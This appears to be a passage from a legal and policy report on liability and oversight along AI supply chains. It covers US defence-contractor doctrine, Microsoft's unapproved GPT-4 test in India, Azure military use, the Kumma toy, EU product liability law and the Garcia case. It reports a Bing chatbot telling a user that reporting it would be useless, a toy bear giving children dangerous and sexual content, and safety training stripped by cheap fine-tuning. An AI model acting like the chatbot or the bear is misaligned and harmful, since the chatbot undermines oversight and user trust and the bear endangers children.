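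- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met those specifications
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that designing military equipment means trading safety against performance, and that the government should make that choice without juries second-guessing it. It added that contractors held liable for such choices would raise their prices to cover the cost.

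The first condition is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can specify what it should write in response to every possible report. The Pentagon instead tests each model on prompts that resemble its intended uses. A court might decide that approval after such tests satisfies the condition. Or it might decide that the Pentagon had bought a finished commercial product, in which case the defence would fail.

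The second condition would be easier to meet. If the Pentagon approved a model that made five errors in a hundred tests, a single error in use would not prove that the model fell short of the specification.

To show that it met the third requirement, warning the government, Anthropic could produce its emails to Michael about Claude's weaknesses. A warning that reached only Palantir might not count. A supplier in a long chain therefore has a reason to warn the final user directly.

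A demand for few refusals could also protect a supplier. If a contract did require "minimal refusal rates", and a model then helped with a strike that its ordinary version would have refused to discuss, OpenAI could argue that the government had specified this behaviour.

*Hencely v. Fluor* (2026) concerned a contractor that had allegedly not done what the military required. In 2016 a suicide bomber at Bagram air base in Afghanistan severely injured Winston Hencely, an American soldier. The bomber worked at the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American engineering company, and had built the bomb there. Army investigators blamed Fluor for failing to supervise him. A lower court dismissed Hencely's claim because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue.

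Together the two rulings suggest how an American court might treat the developer in different versions of the clinic case:

| What went wrong | The developer's likely position |
|---|---|
| An approved model made the kind of error that the Pentagon's tests had revealed | A good defence under *Boyle*, if the court accepts the tests as a specification |
| The developer knew of a weakness and did not report it | No defence under *Boyle* |
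| The developer supplied a version that the Pentagon had not approved | No defence under *Boyle*, and *Hencely* would help the claimant |
| The Pentagon let the model attack on its own, against the usage policy | A good defence, because the developer had warned against that use |

The same reasoning would apply to Palantir if, for example, its engineers had ignored an instruction about which targets to display. Even without a federal defence, a claimant would have to prove negligence or a defective product. The government could also keep the necessary evidence secret, as it did with the American files on Hawija.

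Foreign families would face a further obstacle. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Some of the families sued both the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeal court dismissed the claims in 1992, holding that the exclusion for combat protected the companies too. *Hencely* may have weakened that precedent, but the Navy had authorised the use of Aegis, whereas the military had not authorised Fluor's failure to supervise the bomber. Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States settled that case in 1996, agreeing to pay 61.8 million dollars for the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

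## OpenAI's models sold through Microsoft

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, has given it money and computing power since 2019 in return for licenses to its models. Microsoft builds the models into products such as the Bing search engine and sells access to them through its cloud business, Azure. Azure's customers accept Microsoft's terms, not OpenAI's, so a limit that only OpenAI adopts does not bind them. Anthropic's partner companies, by contrast, accepted its usage policy when they sold Claude to the military.

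The arrangement also affects which models reach the public. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an online forum post, asks whether OpenAI's caution about its own releases matters much if Microsoft can release the same models. Suppose each firm mistakenly approves one in ten unsafe models, independently of the other. If either can release a model alone, about 19 in 100 unsafe models will reach the public, compared with one in 100 if both must agree. In practice, the mistakes would overlap because the firms rely on similar tests, but requiring both to agree would still prevent some unsafe releases.

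### The joint Deployment Safety Board

The two firms set up a joint review of this kind in 2021, before any law required one. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for the British government's AI safety summit. The firms had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one went to the joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release or "downstream deployment". The board reviewed the model's capabilities and documents on how staff had identified, measured and reduced its risks, including the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Microsoft then separately reviewed any product it built with the model.

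Neither company appears to have published the thresholds, the names of the members or the voting rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether one company's members could block a release that the other's wanted. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan (2024) quote the company as saying that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", which implies that the board could also refuse.

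But the board depended on each firm to submit its models. The Lokmat Times, relaying a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, says a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the models' code and weights. Once those teams had a model, Microsoft could run it on its own servers whether or not the board had met.

### The Bing test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. OpenAI announced GPT-4, then its most capable model, only in March 2023. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

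By late November 2022, more than two months before the new Bing launched in the West, some testers in India were complaining on Microsoft's own forum about alarming conversations with Bing's chatbot, Futurism reports. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told a tester named Gupta, "No one will listen to you or believe you," and warned that reporting it would be useless. GPT-4 may not have written this, because Microsoft has said that it had tested chat features based on earlier models in India since 2020.

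In February 2023 a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, had a similarly disturbing conversation with the new Bing. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already been receiving complaints from users for almost three months. Semafor criticised the company for initially not disclosing that it had tested the chatbot in India.

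The missing approval became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald also carried. He said colleagues had told him that Microsoft never got the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company was proud of its safety record.

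Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but the main part proved correct. According to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft had admitted by August 2024 that it used an early GPT-4 in India before the safety approval. Shaw's reference to a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 paper, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

Even a small trial on members of the public is a release, and the board was supposed to review a model before its first one. Microsoft could argue that a small test is a safety measure. Its 2023 paper lists gradual release among the precautions it took with Bing, along with content filters and a cap on the number of exchanges in one conversation. Real users do find problems that testers miss, but the Indian trial can't have worked very well as a precaution if the company launched a chatbot with similar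 faults in February.

If The New Yorker is right that OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft ran it knowing that its partner objected. If OpenAI never objected, Microsoft only skipped the review. In either case, Microsoft could run the test without anything from the board because OpenAI had already handed over the model. A coalition member that plays its red card, by contrast, keeps its own aircraft on the ground.

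### What the missed review cost

Microsoft does not appear to have been penalised for skipping the review, but Altman briefly lost his job. He had not told OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. He had also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central, also drawing on the Journal, writes that the test was seen as a major breach of confidence.

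The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 partly for these reasons. Microsoft offered him a job, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and he was back in charge within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, including Toner, left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting board seat, which it gave up the following year.

The test came up again in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, claimed that it had abandoned its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed to "set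 strong precedents" while the stakes were low, so that people would follow the process once models became more powerful.

Toner said in a recorded deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described.

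Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a charities expert paid by Musk's side, testified that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer was assuming the lawyer's account was true and had no firsthand knowledge of the facts.

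The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The lawsuit concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict did not determine whether Microsoft had broken an obligation to the joint board.

### What remains of the board

Neither company appears to have said whether the joint board still exists, and each now describes its own process. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that an independent committee of its directors would oversee safety in the development and release of models. The committee can delay OpenAI's releases, but OpenAI has not said that the committee can also delay Microsoft's. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has chapters on how the company decides to release AI systems and how it handles sensitive uses.

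OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a more conventional company. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI first got regulators' approval and addressed Microsoft's concerns. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent and kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Those rights include models that reach artificial general intelligence, provided there are "appropriate safety guardrails". The published summary does not specify who decides which guardrails are appropriate. In April 2026 the firms made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, so OpenAI can sell through other clouds and Microsoft can still sell what it has licensed.

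Microsoft therefore still has the models and a licence to use them, which is what it needed to run the Indian test. A joint board could restrain it only if the licence made the board's approval a condition of release. The full licence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever contained such a condition.

### A military ban that did not cover Azure

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using the models to develop weapons or to harm people. WIRED reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had experimented with the models through Microsoft's Azure service in 2023, while the wider ban was in force. OpenAI and Microsoft both told WIRED that OpenAI's policy did not apply, because Azure's customers were subject to Microsoft's terms.

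On that account, nobody broke the ban. Anyone reading OpenAI's policy in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the Pentagon was not allowed to use GPT-4. In fact, the policy only restricted people who bought the model from OpenAI:

| In 2023 | Bought from OpenAI | Bought through Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Terms the customer accepted | OpenAI's | Microsoft's |
| Military use | Prohibited | No general ban |
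| Who could monitor the prompts | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Who could cut the customer off | OpenAI | Microsoft |

Microsoft promises Azure's customers that OpenAI will not see their prompts. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want that promise, but it also keeps OpenAI from checking how Azure's customers use its models. Anthropic could not monitor Claude on classified systems either, but its limits on use at least applied there.

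Microsoft also promoted military uses itself. In April 2024 The Intercept described a presentation that Microsoft had given to the Pentagon the previous October. In it, Microsoft suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create pictures for training battlefield-management software. OpenAI said it had taken no part in the presentation. Microsoft said it had only been describing possibilities and that the Pentagon had not started using DALL-E this way.

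The Israeli military obtained OpenAI's models through Azure too. The Associated Press, which had seen internal data from the companies, reported in February 2025 that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was almost 200 times higher than in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. OpenAI said that it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which is consistent with the sales because the military's contract was with Microsoft.

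OpenAI's ban was in force for only the first three months of that increase. If it had applied to Azure, it would have covered use during the heaviest early bombing of Gaza, but OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to keep it.

According to the Associated Press, the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and could then compare the results with its own targeting systems. An Israeli intelligence officer said the software had mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a grenade launcher. The first person to check the translation missed the mistake, and the officer happened to catch it. The AP did not identify which company's model made the error. OpenAI could hardly have found out, since it saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

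### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

In 2025 Microsoft used its power to refuse this customer. On 6 August *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, had used a separate area of Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes.

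The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 to discuss moving intelligence material to the cloud. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

Three months before the *Guardian* published its investigation, Microsoft announced that a review by its own staff and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. After the investigation came out, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review.

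On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the reviewers had read Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages between staff, but had not opened any of the ministry's files. The records supported parts of a *Guardian* report, including its account of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

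Microsoft could enforce this limit because the services ran on its own computers, whereas OpenAI could not have enforced it against an Azure customer. But the cut-off probably came too late to affect the recordings. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved them out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said that losing Microsoft's services had not harmed the military's operations.

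### What a host can learn about its customers

Microsoft could not have discovered the phone calls from its bills alone. Leaked records showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, which *The Guardian* equated to about 200 million hours of audio, or 58 megabytes per hour. But the bill would have been the same if that space had held about five million hours of video at an ordinary quality of five megabits per second, or copies of many office computers.

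A host has other sources of information, though each has gaps:

| What the host might want to know | How far it can find out |
|---|---|
| How much data a customer keeps, where, and which services it buys | Fully, from billing records |
| What the customer has told its account managers and engineers | Only if they write it down or report it |
| What the stored files contain | By opening them, which its contracts restrict, and not if only the customer has the encryption keys |
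| What the customer asks a hosted AI model | Partly, through automatic filters and human checks of flagged prompts, though some customers are exempt from the checks |
| What the customer does with the answers | Only from outside evidence |
| How the customer uses Microsoft software on its own servers | Only from outside evidence |

Microsoft admitted the last of these gaps when it published its earlier review in May 2025, and added that it could not see the Israeli defence ministry's work on other companies' clouds. The finding of "no evidence" therefore meant much less than it appeared to, because the reviewers could not have seen most of the places where evidence might be.

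Staff may still know more than the official records show, and a company that investigates a customer through its own records depends on the people who wrote them. One intelligence source told *The Guardian* that Microsoft's employees were not supposed to learn exactly what Unit 8200 was storing, but the source thought it was fairly obvious because the unit had asked them for more room for audio files. The newspaper also reported that senior executives worried some employees in Israel had not been fully open during the earlier review.

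The promise not to open customers' files is reasonable, because few hospitals or foreign governments would use a cloud whose owner searched their data whenever a newspaper made an accusation. The September review shows that a host can keep that promise and still enforce a limit, since billing data and staff emails were enough to justify ending the services. But those records could not establish whose calls the unit had recorded, or whether any recording had led to a death.

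### What critics say Microsoft left unexamined

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft workers, objected that the company had cut off only a few services to one unit and kept most of its business with the Israeli military. The group had campaigned against that business for more than a year, and Microsoft dismissed several employees who took part in protests. The objection is fair as far as Unit 8200 is concerned. Most of the critics worried about whether Microsoft's technology had helped to kill people in Gaza, which could not be determined by reviewing one unit's compliance with the terms of service.

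The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator in December 2025 about Microsoft's storage of Israeli military data. Microsoft runs much of its European business from Ireland, and some of the data was there. The council argued that the storage had been unlawful and that the rapid removal of the data had made it harder for the regulator to investigate. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer had chosen to move it, and that the move had not impeded Microsoft's own investigation.

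That answer is correct about Microsoft's investigation, which never needed the files, but it does not help a regulator or court that wants to know what the recordings contained. Microsoft could have kept a sealed copy for a regulator, but without a legal order that might have broken its contract with the ministry. The people whose calls the unit recorded do not appear to have received compensation from Microsoft or Israel.

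Microsoft completed the inquiry in June 2026 and introduced new checks. In November 2025, it had already given employees a confidential way to report worrying uses of its technology and said it would strengthen the human rights checks it makes before signing sensitive contracts.

Checks before signing are probably the more useful of these changes. A customer that wants a large, separate area of the cloud needs the host's engineers to build it, so the host can ask what it is for and refuse if the answer is too vague. The host can also write the answer into the contract, so that a false answer is a breach. After signing, it has to rely on its own staff or on leaks to learn how the customer uses the system. Microsoft's earlier review did not uncover the phone recordings, and the company acted only after journalists uncovered them.

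## Liability along an API resale chain

When OpenAI's models reach users through a toymaker instead of Microsoft, the toymaker accepts OpenAI's own terms. The Singapore company FoloToy sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma, which sent children's questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and spoke the answers. The bear reached the model through an API, which lets one firm's software use another's. In longer API resale chains, a cloud company or another reseller stands between the model's developer and the firm that sells the finished product.

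In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of four AI toys, including a bear called Kumma. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) adds that Kumma explained how to light the matches. Kumma also talked about sex. The news agency AFP reports that the researchers brought up "kink", and that the bear then explained it and asked about the user's own preferences. Some conversations lasted up to an hour. The tests therefore show what the bear could say when pressed, not how often a child would hear it, but a toy for small children should have changed the subject.

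OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. OpenAI's policies forbid any use that endangers or sexualises anyone under 18. "These rules apply to every developer using our API," the company said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. FoloToy at first withdrew only Kumma. It then stopped selling all its toys and began a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*.

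The suspension worked at once because every answer came from OpenAI's computers. Anthropic had no such power over Claude on classified systems. But OpenAI acted only after PIRG had reported the problem, even though it said it monitored developers. FoloToy could also change suppliers. AFP found that, according to the toymaker's website, Kumma was now using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

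A retailer's refusal to sell a toy is harder to get around, because switching to another AI model does not put the toy back on sale. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two toys that PIRG had tested, and that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that Amazon began removing many more AI toys in early December 2026 and introduced strict checks for new ones.

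The published accounts of Kumma mention no injured child, so nobody has had to decide who would compensate one. If a child were injured in the European Union, regulators could fine firms that had breached their duties under the AI Act, and the child could seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive.

### Who becomes a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the firm that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and supplies it under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or acts as a safety component in some machines, have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, keep technical documents, build in logging and human oversight, and have the system assessed before sale.

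Under Article 25, a firm further down the chain becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

If a recruitment agency turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the agency would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would lose that role for the agency's version, but would still have to cooperate with the agency and give it the information and technical access it needed to comply.

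The original provider can avoid that duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in its usage policy can therefore leave the agency with the provider's duties and less help in meeting them. The agency could still rely on another part of Article 25, which requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and assistance they will give. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to provide basic documentation to firms that build on them.

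Kumma would probably not count as high-risk. The Act lists toys among the regulated products, but the AI in a toy is high-risk only if, among other conditions, the toy needs an outside body's approval before sale, and many toys do not.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

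The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a separate test for general-purpose models. A firm that modifies one becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm does not know the original figure, it compares the computing power it used with a third of a fixed threshold instead. Even a firm that exceeds the limit has duties only for what it changed.

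Almost no app maker will reach that threshold, because adapting a model to a new product takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it. The test makes sense for deciding who should document a model's training, but it is a poor measure of danger. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An app maker that did the same would stay far below the Commission's limit.

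### What the new liability rules change

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes firms liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 added 9 December itself, which both the original text and the old rules had left out.

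Article 4 now expressly counts software as a product. Under the recitals, which explain how to read the articles, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the software's defects.

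A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under Article 8, the manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including any defective component it chose to integrate. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective. In Kumma's case, FoloToy would be the bear's manufacturer, and OpenAI would probably be a component manufacturer.

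If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the victim can claim against the warehouse and dispatch company, provided it handles the product in at least two ways, such as storing and packing it. A shop is liable only if no responsible firm in the EU can be found and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

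That last rule may matter a great deal for cheap AI toys. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. Nobody could find out who made it. If such a toy injured a child in the EU, the parents could ask the shop for a name and sue the shop if it could not give one.

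The directive also covers products that change after sale. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may be different by February. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. Under Article 11, they lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within their control. A modification that a firm authorises counts as within its control, even if someone else makes it. A developer that sells a tuning service may therefore be liable for the changes its customers make with it, at least those it permitted.

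A victim can rarely show how a model went wrong. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely. The court may likewise presume that the defect caused the harm. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

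The disclosure rules cover evidence that a defendant has at its disposal, but in a resale chain the evidence may be split among several companies. The app maker may hold the conversation, the cloud company its filter settings, and the developer its pre-release test results. A victim who sues only the app maker may not get the developer's files. The Dutch court in the Hawija case faced a harder version of this problem because the missing files belonged to a foreign state.

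When several firms are liable for the same harm, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, and Article 14 provides for recourse between them under national law. Article 15 prevents firms from limiting or excluding their liability to the victim by contract.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Injury includes psychological harm if a doctor can certify it. The directive would therefore not cover a shocking answer from a bear by itself, or a purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the point about financial loss when discussing companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves the client to absorb the losses its agent causes.

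### Whether bad advice is a defective product

Chatbots do harm mostly through what they tell people, and the EU directive is least clear about this kind of harm. Its recitals count AI systems as products but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book.

The exclusion follows an Austrian case. A newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical newspaper.

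A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the horseradish column, but the argument is weaker for software because the chatbot produces the answer itself and its design determines whether it answers at all. A bear that explains to a small child how to light matches lacks a safeguard that parents could reasonably expect. Courts will probably treat the missing safeguard as a defect, but no court has yet applied the new rules.

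### Which countries are ready

All 27 member states must have the directive in national law by 9 December. In late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had draft laws, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the Bundestag has since passed Germany's law, in October. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria published a draft that month but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app himself, advises other small developers to prepare as though the new law already applied.

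The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and an injured person normally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that is not enough, the injured person may be able to sue the state for being late, but recovering compensation that way is slow.

National laws will also differ in places. The directive excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland does not allow this defence, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. For AI, the defence may be less useful than it sounds, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, and researchers already know that language models give false and dangerous answers.

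### One injury, three firms

Suppose that in 2027 a German firm sells an app that answers questions about medicines. The app uses an American developer's model, which the firm buys through a cloud reseller in Ireland. The model comes with a filter that blocks instructions about doses. With the developer's permission, the reseller lets customers switch the filter off. The firm switches it off because it also blocks harmless questions. The app then tells a woman to take four times her prescribed dose. She suffers permanent injuries, and her care and lost earnings come to 1 million euros.

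A person harmed by the app can sue the app maker as its manufacturer. The app maker cannot avoid liability by blaming the model, because it chose to build the model into its product.

The developer has a better defence. It is liable only if its model was itself defective, and Article 11 exempts a component maker that proves the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer would argue that its model was safe with the filter on. The claimant would reply that the developer had allowed customers to remove the filter, so it should have expected some to do so. The defence would be much stronger if the developer had forbidden this and the app maker had bypassed the filter anyway.

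The reseller's position depends on what it does:

| The reseller's role | Its liability to the victim |
|---|---|
| Sells the model under its own brand | Liable as a manufacturer |
| Brings a non-European developer's model onto the EU market | Liable as an importer |
| Resells a model that is already on the EU market, under the developer's name | Liable only if it fails to identify a responsible firm in time |
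| Rents out computing power and does not supply the model | Probably not liable |

In this example the reseller is the importer, so it is liable for a defective model even if it did nothing wrong. If the court finds the model defective, the claimant can therefore demand the full million from any of the three firms, which can then argue about their shares. Suppose a German court assigns 60 per cent to the app maker, 30 per cent to the developer and 10 per cent to the reseller, which let the app maker switch off the filter without giving a reason.

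API terms can change that result. Providers commonly cap what they owe a customer at the fees the customer paid over the past year. Many also require the customer to indemnify them against claims arising from its product. Suppose the app maker accepted a cap of 40,000 euros on what the developer and the reseller together owe it. If the woman sues the app maker, it pays her a million euros and recovers only 40,000. But if she sues the developer, the cap may not protect the developer, because it limits only claims by the app maker.

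With an indemnity, the app maker bears everything, whomever she sues, unless it is bankrupt:

| Final cost, in thousands of euros | App maker | Developer | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Cap, and the victim sues the app maker | 960 | 30 | 10 |
| Cap, and the victim sues the developer | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| App maker indemnifies the others | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Indemnity, but the app maker is bankrupt and the victim sues the developer | 0 | 900 | 100 |

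She receives the whole million in each case. She would receive nothing if the app maker were bankrupt and the developer proved that its model was not at fault, because the reseller would be liable as importer only if the developer were liable. Article 8 allows member states to set up compensation funds for such victims but does not require them to. Her compensation depends far more on the developer's defence than on anything in the API terms.

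Courts may not always enforce these clauses. German judges, for example, often refuse to enforce one-sided liability limits in standard terms, even between businesses. The directive's one express rule on waivers between firms lets a small software company and the manufacturer using its software agree that the manufacturer will not seek recourse against the software company. This protects a small supplier against a large customer, but in an API chain the supplier is usually the larger firm, and a small app maker gets no similar protection against the developer that supplies it. Reed Smith advises companies to review their recourse and indemnity clauses before the new rules take effect.

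The AI Act may also affect her claim. A court must presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. An app that advises on doses could count as a medical device, and then probably as a high-risk AI system. But the high-risk rules for such products do not apply until August 2028, so before then she would have to rely on a breach of existing medical device rules.

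### Garcia and the American position

American courts have no single rule like the directive. The best-known case on liability along an AI supply chain is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, and Google.

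Character Technologies argued that strict product liability did not apply because its app was software, not a physical object, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let the claim proceed. She distinguished the app's design from the ideas in its conversations. Winston & Strawn (2025) quotes her as writing that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A European court could use the same distinction to avoid applying the horseradish case.

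Garcia argued that Google, which had not sold the app, was liable as the maker of a component. Two former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies, and Google later licensed the company's technology and rehired them. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, she alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Google replied that she had not identified any Google component in the app.

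Conway found the allegations sufficient for the case to continue. She also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongs. That claim depended on what Google knew, as a state's responsibility for aiding or assisting another state does. Garcia's lawyer told Law360 that the ruling on components was historic (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Google strongly disagreed and said it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

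On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that Google had made a component. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court will rule on Google's role in the case.

Google's alleged position was also unusual. Many American courts hold the supplier of a component liable if the component itself is defective. If it is not, the supplier is liable only if it played a substantial part in building the component into a product and the combination was dangerous. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers through an API, and has never spoken to most of them, would have a better defence than Google. The directive has no participation test, but a European claimant must still show that the component was defective.

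American victims may also bear more of the risk that a defendant goes bankrupt. Florida, for instance, has largely abolished joint and several liability, so each firm pays only its own share. If the woman in the example had lived there, the app maker's bankruptcy would have cost her 600,000 of her million.

### Who controls the risk

Developers say that the firm selling the product controls the risk. That firm chooses the users, writes the instructions that shape the model's answers and decides which safeguards to keep. OpenAI's model serves lawyers, programmers and toymakers, whereas FoloToy knew that its customers were children. A developer may not see the conversations, as when customers buy OpenAI's models through Azure.

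Firms that build on the models reply that they cannot inspect the models they buy. They don't know what data a model was trained on, they can test only a small sample of its possible answers, and the developer may change it at short notice. They usually can't negotiate the developer's terms. Only the developer can retrain the model to refuse dangerous questions reliably, and it can spread the cost of doing so across all its customers.

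Each side is right about part of the risk. FoloToy could have tested its bear by asking it about matches, as PIRG did, but it could not have found out why the model answered. Although OpenAI could not have known what every toymaker was doing, it could have asked any customer selling to children for test results before giving it access. Letting the victim sue either firm and then dividing the cost between them, as the directive does, suits this division of knowledge and control better than a rule that makes one of them liable in advance. An indemnity removes much of that benefit, because the developer has little reason to spend money on safety as long as its customers can pay.

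Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that each firm in an AI supply chain can see only a few steps beyond its own, a limit they call the accountability horizon. A firm may not know who supplies its supplier, or what its customer's customers do. Basing liability only on what a firm knew is therefore risky, since firms have little reason to look further.

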